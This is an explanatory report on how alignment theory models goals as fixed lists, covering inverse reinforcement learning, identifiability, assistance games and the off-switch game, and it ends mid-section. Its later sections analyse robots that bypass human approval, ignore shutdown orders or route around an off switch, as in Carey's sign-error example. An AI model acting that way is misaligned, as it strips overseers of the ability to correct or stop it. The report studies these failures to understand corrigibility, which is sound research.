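# What formal alignment frameworks lose by treating goals as a discrete list

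## What alignment theories mean by a goal, and where the list comes in

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to act as their builders and users intend. Theoretical work in the field usually begins by writing an agent's goal as a mathematical object. Researchers can then calculate what an agent with that goal would do, infer the goal from the agent's behaviour, or prove something about every agent whose goal has a certain form.

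Theorists very often model a goal as an entry on a list. In some models, a robot's user has one of several candidate goals, and the robot must find out which. In others, a person ranks a set of outcomes, or training leaves an AI with one of many possible goals and the theorist asks what share of them are dangerous. This report uses "goal list" for any set of separate, countable goals, or of the outcomes or attributes that goals are defined over, that a theorist fixes before the analysis starts. Human goals are not much like this. People want different things in different settings, form new wants from old ones, and leave much undecided. The goals of trained AI systems may be no tidier. How much this matters for a given result depends on where the theorist uses the list.

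### States, rewards and utilities

Suppose Ruth is in her kitchen and wants a drink. The standard formal model of her situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (Ruth is thirsty, has coffee, has tea, has water), a set of actions (brew coffee, brew tea, pour water) and a table of probabilities for which state follows each action. In this example, the coffee machine jams half the time and leaves her thirsty, while the kettle never fails. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "when thirsty, brew coffee". A reward function assigns a number to each step of experience. In the simplest version, the number depends only on the current state. Ruth might get 3 for coffee, 2 for tea, 1 for water and 0 for being thirsty.

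The agent aims to maximize the sum of these numbers over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the process ends when Ruth has her drink. Brewing tea is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Trying the coffee machine until it works is worth V, where V = 0.9 × (½ × 3 + ½ × V), so V is about 2.45 and coffee is the better choice. If Ruth were more impatient, with γ below one half, tea would be the better choice even though the rewards are the same.

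A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers higher expected numbers. An outcome may be a final state or a whole history. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) assigns utility to whole trajectories, which are complete records of what happened from the first step to the last. Ruth can then value a day of coffee followed by tea above a day of two coffees, even though she likes a cup of coffee more than a cup of tea. Adding up fixed rewards of 3 per coffee and 2 per tea would instead rank the two coffees higher, 6 to 5, which is a small example of the limits on what rewards can express.

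The numbers have no meaning of their own, since doubling all of Ruth's rewards would not change what she does. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence in a language. The function is notation, and its content is the preference among policies that it picks out. They also name two properties that most formal accounts of goals try to capture. Goals steer behaviour towards whatever would achieve them, and they combine with each other and with new knowledge about the world.

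### Four kinds of list

The most literal kind of list is a finite set of candidate goals. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) begins with an example. An agent keeps steering back to one state, where it sometimes stays and sometimes drifts into one of two others. Any of the three states might be what attracts it, so at least three reward functions explain the behaviour.

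Ramachandran and Amir allow more than three candidates. They number the states from 1 to N and represent a reward function as a vector of N real numbers. Ruth's is (0, 3, 2, 1). There are infinitely many vectors between any two, so the possible goals form a continuous space and can't be written out as a list. Many alignment frameworks work this way, and the complaint that they treat goals as a finite list is literally false of them. The finite list is of outcomes. Ruth's four numbers can express any strength of liking for coffee, tea or water, but they can't represent hot chocolate or whether she drinks alone.

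The same is true of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theorem behind utility functions, which in Levine's statement starts from a finite set of outcomes. Levine also describes active inference, a tradition from neuroscience that writes a goal as a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. If nearly all of a person's distribution lies on being at normal body temperature, a chill is surprising, and putting on a coat brings their observations back into line. Active inference describes wanting quite differently, but it also has to start from a set of possible observations.

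Theorists also use fixed sets of attributes. Ruth's goal, for example, could be a set of weights on warmth, caffeine and price instead of a separate score for every drink. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) takes a similar approach when the state space may be infinite, approximating the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features. The weights vary continuously, but the set of features is fixed. Outside the mathematics, the best-known attribute list in alignment is probably "helpful, honest and harmless", which the AI company Anthropic proposed for language models.

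The last kind of list can hold only one item. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent as a tuple of components, one of which is G, a goal specification, "possibly partial, possibly evolving". The specification can therefore be incomplete or change over time, but each agent has only one. Ramachandran and Amir likewise assume that the person they observe maximises one reward function throughout and follows a policy that does not change over time. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) point out that a single function may need to be very complicated to explain everything a person did, whereas splitting the observations into groups allows a much simpler function for each group.

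These habits appear to be widespread, though the best count of them has weaknesses. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 87% used utility maximisation, 82% let preferences stand in for values and 53% treated values as static. They found the papers by following citations from four works, most of them about training models on human preferences, so the first two figures were bound to be high. The third is unreliable because pairs of annotators agreed only 51% of the time, little better than chance, on whether a paper treated values as static.

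### Goals that do not fit

Ruth's preferences have been suspiciously neat so far. There are at least four ways in which they could depart from the list.

Goals might depend on context, guiding behaviour in some situations and not in others. For example, Ruth wants coffee at work, but at home she wants tea and would turn down coffee. No single ranking of coffee and tea captures this. A theorist can reply by listing "coffee at work" and "coffee at home" as separate outcomes, but this redescription always makes the list longer.

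Ruth might also want something hot without caffeine, and then a glass of water before bed. This is a compositional goal, built from smaller goals by rules such as "and", "not" and "then". Abel and Ho's example is running the Boston marathon without getting injured. A runner with that goal still trains, but lengthens the practice runs gradually. Anyone who understands the two parts can work this out without having met the combination before. A plain list would include the combined goal as one more entry, without showing how it relates to its parts.

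A partially specified goal leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked or omits things that matter. Ruth prefers either a very good espresso or a very good Darjeeling to water, but she has no ranking of the two. If she were indifferent between them, taking ten pence off the espresso would decide the matter, and it does not. She has also never considered whether she minds plastic cups. Organisations have many such goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the examples of an artist who wants to make a "good" piece of art and a university department that wants new scientific insight. It adds that some goals are never stated explicitly, so observers can only infer them from conduct. The standard theorem about utility rules out unranked pairs by assumption, because its completeness axiom requires that the agent can compare any two options.

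Finally, Ruth may have no single goal. The smell of the station café prompts her to buy coffee, a colleague getting up prompts her to come along for tea, and a dry throat prompts her to go to the tap. Each response comes from a shard, a learned influence on decisions that particular contexts activate. On a cold morning, several shards may influence her at once, whereas with an ordinary context-dependent goal, the situation selects one clear aim. Shard theory proposes that training produces agents with shards. This is at least compatible with Levine's observation that an AI trained on a reward function often does not adopt that reward as its own goal.

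*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly objects that aligning AI with a person's reward function assumes the person's preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and other people.

### Equal shares, and shares of what

To reason with a list of candidates, an observer must first give each one a probability. The probabilities assigned before any evidence are called the prior. When nothing favours one candidate over another, equal probabilities seem natural, a rule that John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* states it, if exactly one of n possibilities must be true and the evidence favours none of them, each has probability 1/n.

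However, n depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells Keynes's example of a book that nobody in the room has seen. If the cover is either red or not red, there are two possibilities, so red gets 1/2. If the publisher uses only red, blue and green, and we count each colour as a possibility, red gets 1/3. We have learned nothing that favours or disfavours red, but have split "not red" in two. Keynes's own version ends in contradiction. Red, black and blue each get 1/2 when compared with "not red", "not black" and "not blue", so three mutually exclusive colours have a total probability of 3/2.

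Individuation is the choice of what counts as one goal or outcome rather than several, and the principle of indifference gives no guidance on it. Always using the finest available division doesn't work for colours, because the spectrum is continuous and has no finest division. Norton shows that assigning equal probability to equal stretches of the spectrum doesn't help either, because the stretches can be equal in wavelength or in frequency but not in both. For example, the bands from 400 to 500 and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide in wavelength, but the first is more than twice as wide in frequency.

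The choice of how to divide the possibilities can also determine how much an observer learns from evidence, so more evidence won't always reduce the effect of that choice. Suppose Ruth has coffee or tea on each of ten mornings, and an observer sees nine coffees in a row. If the observer began by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible sequences, coffee and tea are still equally likely on the tenth morning, and would be after a run of any length. If the observer instead assigned equal probability to the eleven possible totals of coffees, from zero to ten, then ten coffees had a prior probability of 1/11. Nine coffees followed by a tea is one of ten sequences with exactly one tea, so its prior probability was 1/110. The odds of a tenth coffee are therefore ten to one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap favoured this second division, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates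 with coins, but the axioms of probability do not require it.

A continuous space of goals has the same problem. For an observer who is "completely agnostic", Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior, which makes every reward within some range equally likely at every state, independently of the other states. If the three states are coffee, tea and water, then by symmetry the chance that Ruth likes coffee best is 1/3. If the model instead distinguishes coffee in the white mug from coffee in the blue mug, two of the four states are coffee, and the chance that her favourite is a coffee rises to 1/2, even though a second mug should not affect that chance.

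Some defenders of the principle would restrict it to cases where the conflict does not arise. Others accept that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided and think it should, because the language people use to describe a situation already reflects what they know about it. A third group holds that the evidence does favour some possibilities over others in the troublesome cases, but that this is hard to see. Other cases cause no serious worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) observes that when a prize is behind one of three doors, the probability for each door is plainly 1/3.

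The second reply seems the most useful one for alignment, but if the division carries knowledge, somebody has to have that knowledge. In physics, assigning equal probability to each arrangement of particles gives the right statistics for photons under one way of counting arrangements and for electrons under another, while a third way (Maxwell–Boltzmann) fits no known particle. Nobody could have worked out which way of counting applies to which particle by reflection alone. A theorist who divides up the goals an AI might have is in a similar position, usually without experiments to help.

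### The case for having a list anyway

One reason to keep the list is that finite minds consider only finitely many options. If Ruth chooses among three drinks on twenty occasions, there are about 3.5 billion possible histories, too many for her to compare. Levine counts this as a serious drawback of the classical picture of a rational agent, which has to choose among exponentially many trajectories and update its beliefs exactly. That updating takes more computation as the number of states grows. An agent or researcher who needs an answer in a reasonable time has to work with something much smaller.

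Inference also needs a defined space of goals, because an observer can judge that behaviour makes one goal more probable only by comparing it with others. Ramachandran and Amir use an algorithm that avoids the hardest part of the calculation by moving between neighbouring reward vectors and using only the ratio of their probabilities. The vectors lie on a grid, which turns the continuous space back into separate points. This lets them prove that, with N states, a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the algorithm samples from the right distribution, to within an error ε, in a number of steps that grows like N² log(1/ε), a bound that requires N to be finite.

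Abel and Ho make a similar point about rewards that depend only on the current state. Much of the popularity of such rewards comes from dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working back from the values of later states. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers may have chosen the rules for combining rewards to keep that calculation easy. This is a respectable reason to choose a formalism, but it is not evidence about what goals are like.

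I think these are good arguments for some finite representation, but weaker ones for a list completed in advance. Ruth can walk into a café, read a drink on the board that she has never heard of, and want it. She has considered only finitely many options, but nobody had listed this one as a goal of hers before she read the board. A small vocabulary with rules for combining its parts is also finite, and it can generate infinitely many goals. It can keep the computational advantages too. In Abel and Ho's comparison of goal languages, temporal logic, which adds words such as "then" and "until", expresses more than state-by-state rewards do and still permits dynamic programming. They note an exception for lexicographic goals, in which one aim takes absolute priority over another. These also express more than state-by-state rewards do, but they don't support dynamic programming.

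## Working out a person's goal from their behaviour

To help Ruth, a machine has to find out what she wants, and often the only evidence is what she does. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Some researchers use the inverse method only to imitate an expert, and then a wrong reward function does no harm if it produces the right behaviour. But an assistant needs the right reward function, because it will have to act for Ruth in situations where it has never watched her.

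### From choices to rewards

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that a person always acts optimally. Her action in each state must then be worth at least as much to her as any alternative, and each comparison rules out some reward functions. Ruth brews coffee whenever she is thirsty, even though her coffee machine jams half the time. If being thirsty has a reward of zero and her discount factor is 0.9, brewing coffee is optimal only if coffee's reward is at least 1.1 times that of either tea or water.

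The rewards (0, 3, 2, 1) for thirst, coffee, tea and water pass this test. So do (0, 3, 1, 2), which put water above tea, and (0, 0, 0, 0), which make every choice equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They respond by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the next-best option by a wide margin, and they add a penalty that favours simple reward functions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

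Strict optimality has another drawback. If Ruth once pours water by mistake, the comparison rules out her true rewards. Ramachandran and Amir therefore assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward Ruth can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the best action. Her Q values are 2.45 for coffee, 1.8 for tea and 0.9 for water. With β = 0 she chooses at random. With β = 1 she chooses coffee 58% of the time, tea 30% and water 12%, and with β = 5 she chooses coffee 96% of the time.

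The machine then applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning takes a candidate reward function R, works out the Q values, and uses them to calculate the probability of each action the person took. It multiplies these probabilities together, then multiplies the result by the candidate's prior. After doing this for every candidate, it rescales the results to add up to 1, so a candidate can gain probability only if others on the list lose it. A goal missing from the list has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability.

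### Coffee in the morning, tea in the evening

Suppose the machine watches Ruth have coffee on 12 mornings and tea on 8 evenings. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that under each goal Ruth chooses the matching drink with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

| Candidate goal | Probability of the 20 choices | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee | 0.9¹² × 0.1⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Likes tea | 0.1¹² × 0.9⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
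| Coffee in the morning, tea in the evening | 0.9²⁰ | 0.12 |

If the list holds only "likes coffee" and "likes tea", with equal priors, the odds in favour of "likes coffee" are 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1. The machine assigns a 99.98% probability to Ruth liking coffee and serves it to her at night, although she had tea every evening it observed. If the list also holds "coffee in the morning, tea in the evening", the odds in favour of this third goal over "likes coffee" are 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1.

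The first machine applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the rule only compares the candidates with each other and does not test whether any of them is good. A separate test would have revealed the problem, since somebody who likes coffee should choose tea about twice in 20 choices, and the chance of eight or more teas is about 1 in 2,400. This is a fair defence of short lists, provided that somebody runs the test. But a machine that also estimates how noisy Ruth's choices are will settle on a probability of 0.6 for coffee, which exactly matches 12 coffees in 20. It then concludes that she is careless and mildly prefers coffee, and a test based on the number of teas no longer detects the error. Only the timing of the teas reveals it. If the context-dependent goal were on the list, it would still win by about 85,000 to 1.

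A continuous space of rewards solves the problem only if the theorist also splits each state into a morning version and an evening version.

### The price of more entries

With k goals and m contexts, there are kᵐ ways to assign a goal to each context. If the goals are two drinks and the contexts are two times of day, there are four candidate assignments. With three drinks, and a morning, afternoon and evening for each day of the week, there are 3²¹, or about 10 billion.

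Nobody needs to write these out if the machine treats the 21 contexts as separate problems, because it then has only three candidates to compare in each, 63 in all. However, it also learns nothing about one context from another. After 12 mornings and 8 evenings, it still assigns coffee and tea equal probability at three in the afternoon. The observer who gave equal probability to all 1,024 sequences of drinks had the same trouble. To learn across contexts, the machine needs a prior that treats some of them as alike, and somebody has to decide which. One option is to favour short rules such as "coffee before noon, otherwise tea", which treats goals as small programs.

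Another approach is to group the observations and fit a separate reward function to each group. Michini and How do this, partly to reduce the computation needed to search for rewards. Other researchers have also extended inverse reinforcement learning to several reward functions. But even after grouping Ruth's past choices, the machine must still predict at nine in the evening which group her next choice will belong to, and that requires some model of what makes her switch.

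### What Ruth could have chosen

The figure of 43 million to 1 also depends on a list of options, because the formula for noisy choice compares what Ruth did with everything else she could have done. Suppose her building switches off the coffee machine at six. Someone who always prefers coffee will then have tea in the evening, because it is the best drink left. If she picks tea over water with probability 0.9, "likes coffee" explains all 20 choices exactly as well as the context-dependent goal does. A machine that still lists coffee as an evening option will assign a probability close to 1 to a context-dependent goal that Ruth does not have.

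Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava and a goal square. The robot inferred the person's rewards twice, once using the true set of routes the person could have shown and once using a wrong set. They then measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on the second inference instead of the first. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so a wrong set often made no difference to the reward. When both sets contained the best route, a set that was too small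 tended to make the robot overconfident and a set that was too large made it underconfident. On average, the losses and gains from these two errors cancelled exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if the person would show the same route from either set and each pair of true and assumed sets is as likely as the same pair swapped.

The serious losses came when the robot wrongly believed that the person could take the best route, and the routes the person actually had and the routes the robot thought they had each included some that the other lacked. These losses could be ten times as large as the worst losses from the most similar types of error. In the extreme case, the person's best available route is the worst of those the robot thinks they have, so the robot infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants.

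People tend to hear "goal" as "end", and this habit can cause such trouble. In a further test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The robot inferred that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, and it learned badly wrong rewards. If the person picks an option missing from the robot's set, the robot has observed something it considers impossible, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on a safe policy. This safeguard doesn't help when the robot wrongly includes an option, because that error doesn't produce an observation the robot considers impossible.

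### Rewards that the same behaviour cannot tell apart

Suppose now the machine has an unlimited record of Ruth's behaviour, knows her options and has a correct model of her noise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly what the machine can learn. They consider every reward function over a fixed, finite set of states and actions, where the reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

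Two reward functions provably produce the same noisily rational behaviour if and only if one can be turned into the other using two kinds of change. One kind moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, Ruth's coffee machine jams half the time. She might get a reward of 3 when it makes coffee and 0 when it jams, or 0 for the coffee and 3 for the jam because she enjoys watching the machine fail. Each attempt is worth 1.5 on average in both cases, so she behaves the same way.

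The other kind, called potential shaping, gives some reward early and takes it back later. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on where Ruth started, so they give her no reason to act differently.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing in the kitchen changes, because all the reward functions that fit Ruth's behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. The machine can therefore act on any of them. An agent's occasional mistakes are useful here because they reveal which mistakes she minds more. Perfectly optimal behaviour shows which policies are best, but usually not how the others compare.

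Once somebody repairs the coffee machine, the Ruth who likes coffee gets a reward of 3 from every attempt, while the Ruth who likes the machine to jam gets nothing and would be better off with tea. An assistant that learned the wrong reward will serve the wrong drink. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the change in how the environment works, every set of rewards that the old behaviour could not distinguish includes some that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference.

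Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* how to resolve the ambiguity for similar noisy agents by observing them pursue the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Watching Ruth use both the faulty machine and the repaired one would show whether she likes coffee or jams.

Combining observations of a person from two settings works only if her reward is the same in both. If Ruth wants coffee at work and tea at home, a machine that combines the observations will fit one reward function to two goals. Observing people in varied settings is the natural way to reduce ambiguity about their goals, but it can cause this error when their goals depend on context. A careful observer could look for signs that no single reward fits both settings, but would then need another way to reduce the ambiguity within each.

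### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of human choice is exactly right, so Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model are harmless. If the machine assumes that people are optimal, no error is harmless. If it assumes that they are noisily rational, it can be wrong about how noisy their choices are (β) and still rank all policies correctly. Under the same assumption, it can still identify the best policies when people make mistakes in any pattern, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best action most often in each state.

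This result supports the common practice of modelling people crudely, but it assumes that there is a true ranking to find. In a model with one state for "thirsty" and no record of the time of day, Ruth chooses coffee 60% of the time, so the machine ranks coffee first. That would be correct if she always preferred coffee and sometimes chose tea by mistake, but if she wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, no single ranking of the two drinks is correct.

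None of the standard models tolerate a mistake about the discount factor or about how the environment works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a small mistake is not guaranteed to have a small effect, although in 2023 they had thought it presumably would. They measure the distance between two reward functions as 0 when both rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the orders are opposite. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. However small the mistake, inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is below 0.5.

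A version of their example shows why. Suppose that Ruth can walk to her desk directly or by way of the biscuit tin, and that we add 900 to her reward for going to the tin and subtract 1,000 from her reward for then walking from the tin to the desk. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and her behaviour stays the same. With a factor of 0.89, they leave a bonus of 10 for going to the tin, which is more than any drink is worth to her. An assistant that has learned the altered rewards and plans with 0.89 will always go to the tin. Larger changes to the rewards can make the bonus arbitrarily large. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor is hard to avoid, since estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. People also seem to discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows, while the standard models assume a constant rate.

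Skalse and Abate also show that a slight error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred goal. Someone who barely prefers coffee and someone who barely prefers tea both choose each drink about half the time, so a finite sample of their choices may not distinguish them. Confusing the two would matter little, since neither would much mind the wrong drink, but Skalse and Abate's measure counts it as the largest possible error because it ignores how strongly a person cares.

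These are all worst-case results. They show that terrible reward functions fit the data, but no sensible algorithm would pick the one in the biscuit tin example. But experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study in which Chan, Critch and Dragan tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models of the person could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

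### Restricting the rewards

An obvious remedy is to exclude strange reward functions in advance. Skalse and Abate consider the case where both the true reward and the machine's answer must come from a chosen set. Their positive results about ambiguity hold for any such set, and tolerance of an error in the model carries over too. Some of the negative results no longer hold. For example, if rewards may depend only on the current state and action, Ruth cannot prefer jams to coffee when both result from the same button press, and the proof about changed environments no longer applies. If only one transition carries any reward, the proof about discount factors also fails, but only because the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are best. A set with one member leaves no ambiguity at all, which shows that a short list can make inference look easy simply by leaving out the alternatives.

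These results hold for any set of candidate goals, finite or infinite, however simple or elaborate the goals are. But they still depend on a fixed list of outcomes, because every candidate is a reward function over the same states and actions. If the states leave out the hour, no such set contains Ruth's real goal, so the requirement that the true reward belong to the set fails. Adding the hour to the states makes the theorems apply again, in a larger space, but the theorems cannot be used to determine whether the hour is enough or whether Ruth's choice also depends on the weather and the company.

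Skalse and Abate also describe a probabilistic version. If the true reward is simple with probability 95%, and the machine always picks a simple reward when one fits, then any guarantee that holds for the set of simple rewards holds with probability at least 95%. This approach relies heavily on the assumption of simplicity, and it helps only if the machine already has an adequate model of how Ruth turns her rewards into choices.

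### Wanting something or choosing badly

A more ambitious approach is for a machine to learn Ruth's goals and her irrational habits together. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a learner that tries to infer both from a single stream of behaviour and prefers the simplest combination will always face degenerate solutions that fail to solve the problem.

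In this reasoning, each explanation of Ruth's behaviour pairs a reward function with a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into actions. Suppose a complete description of her behaviour takes a thousand words. She might be perfectly rational and get a reward for doing exactly what those words describe. She might instead get a penalty for doing it and be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what is worst for her. Or she might want nothing and follow the description by reflex. Each explanation takes only a few words more than the description. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour, because any correct explanation also generates that behaviour.

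The true account of Ruth's behaviour is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it describes her real preferences and weaknesses in full, and that takes more information than her behaviour alone reveals. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to choose it. Observing more behaviour of the same kind doesn't help either, because all of the accounts predict the same actions.

Context-dependent goals cannot make the formal result much worse, since any reward function is already compatible with any behaviour given a suitable planner. But they do weaken the most natural way around it, which is to assume that each person has one stable ranking and that departures from it are mistakes. On that assumption, Ruth likes coffee and her evening teas are a bad habit. If goals can change with context, the teas may be just what she wants. The clause "in the evening, tea" is equally long whether it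 describes her goals or her habits, so simplicity cannot be used to decide between the two explanations. The assistant needs to know which is right, because it should offer her coffee at night only if the teas are a bad habit.

Assuming that people always want what they choose goes too far the other way, because it treats every slip and addiction as a preference. Some middle position must be right, and people find one when they interpret each other. They use assumptions about human nature that they did not derive from the behaviour of the person they are interpreting. A machine could try to learn such assumptions separately, for example from tasks where researchers already know what people want. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the model of the person and the reward in two steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

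The machine could also ask Ruth. Her answer is still behaviour, so the formal problem remains, but assuming that people usually answer such questions truthfully is much weaker than assuming a complete theory of their mistakes. The machine could go further and let her overrule it when it guesses wrong. The off-switch game models this situation.

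## Deferring to a human when the right goal is not on the list

The off-switch game is a special case of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work together for the person's benefit, but only the person knows what would benefit them.

### A reward that only one player knows

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. That reward depends on the state of the world, on what each player does, and on a parameter θ that describes the person's preferences. At the start, θ is drawn from a set Θ, which is the goal list, using a prior that both players know. Only the person sees θ, and it stays fixed throughout the game.

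When a person and a robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot what she values. Suppose Ruth values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she does that here, a robot that expects her to act as if she were alone, and that started with a uniform prior on the value of a paperclip, makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if they were alone, so it does not account for this kind of teaching.

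Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a planning problem for a single agent. The number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states times the number of entries in Θ, so a long list requires a lot of computation. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments used around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the list doesn't have to be short. But even with a list that long, any goal its structure cannot express has zero probability.

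### What a machine gains by asking

Suppose the robot is considering ordering Ruth a year's supply of coffee. The order is worth U to her, and switching the robot off is worth 0. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can place the order without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. Ruth knows U, so if the robot waits, she lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

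Without consulting her, the robot can expect either E[U] from acting or 0 from switching itself off, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, it gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to U = +3, because Ruth likes coffee, and 0.3 to U = −5, because she may be giving it up. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, because Ruth would stop the order if U were −5. Waiting is better than acting by 1.5, the expected loss that she prevents.

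Now suppose the robot's list holds only +3 and +1, meaning she either loves coffee or quite likes it. The robot expects her to approve in both cases, so it expects to gain nothing by deferring. It expects the same even if she is giving up coffee and the true value is −5.

A tie gives little protection, because any small drawback to waiting will break it, and so will the possibility that Ruth makes mistakes. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she approves an order worth +3 about 95% of the time and one worth +1 about 73% of the time. With the two values equally likely, acting is worth 2 and waiting only 1.79, so the robot bypasses her. The same noise hardly affects the robot that had −5 on its list, for which waiting is still worth 1.99, against 0.6 for acting.

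Deferring requires a much less accurate list of goals than inference does. If the robot had listed −1 instead of −5, waiting would still be worth 2.1, more than the 1.8 from acting. The robot would be wrong about how much Ruth minds, but she knows how much she minds and makes the decision herself. The robot only needs to list some candidate goal under which the action is bad. Deferring also works when goals depend on context. If the robot offers Ruth coffee in the evening, she judges the offer by what she wants then, so the robot doesn't need to know why that differs from what she wants in the morning.

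Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot extremely uncertain about everything makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When every goal on the list approves

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can leave the right goal off a robot's list. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than shutting down, so nothing it learns about θ gives it a reason to obey an order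 to stop. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The other cases yield at most 2 each, so the human's expected reward is negative whatever orders they give.

Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order fixes this example. The human tells it to take the safe action, and then to shut down if it reaches the state where the off switch works. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one takes the risky action, reaches the switch and shuts down for 0, so the average is 0.9. However, a faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can find a way around it. Carey also considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then working robots shut down too. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down succeeds if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its total reward and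 fails if avoiding it slightly raises that total. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that this is a real problem but replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. That seems a fair reply about sign errors but a less convincing one about missing goals, because a finite list can leave something out even when the programmers make no mistakes. As Carey points out, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Bayesian reasoning over all possible value functions is intractable. The positive results tend to have demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game respects shutdown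 under four conditions, including that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

### Missing features and extra ones

The harm an incomplete model does in practice depends on what it leaves out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The person's reward is a weighted sum of features of each action. The robot estimates the weights from the orders and takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even when that means disobeying.

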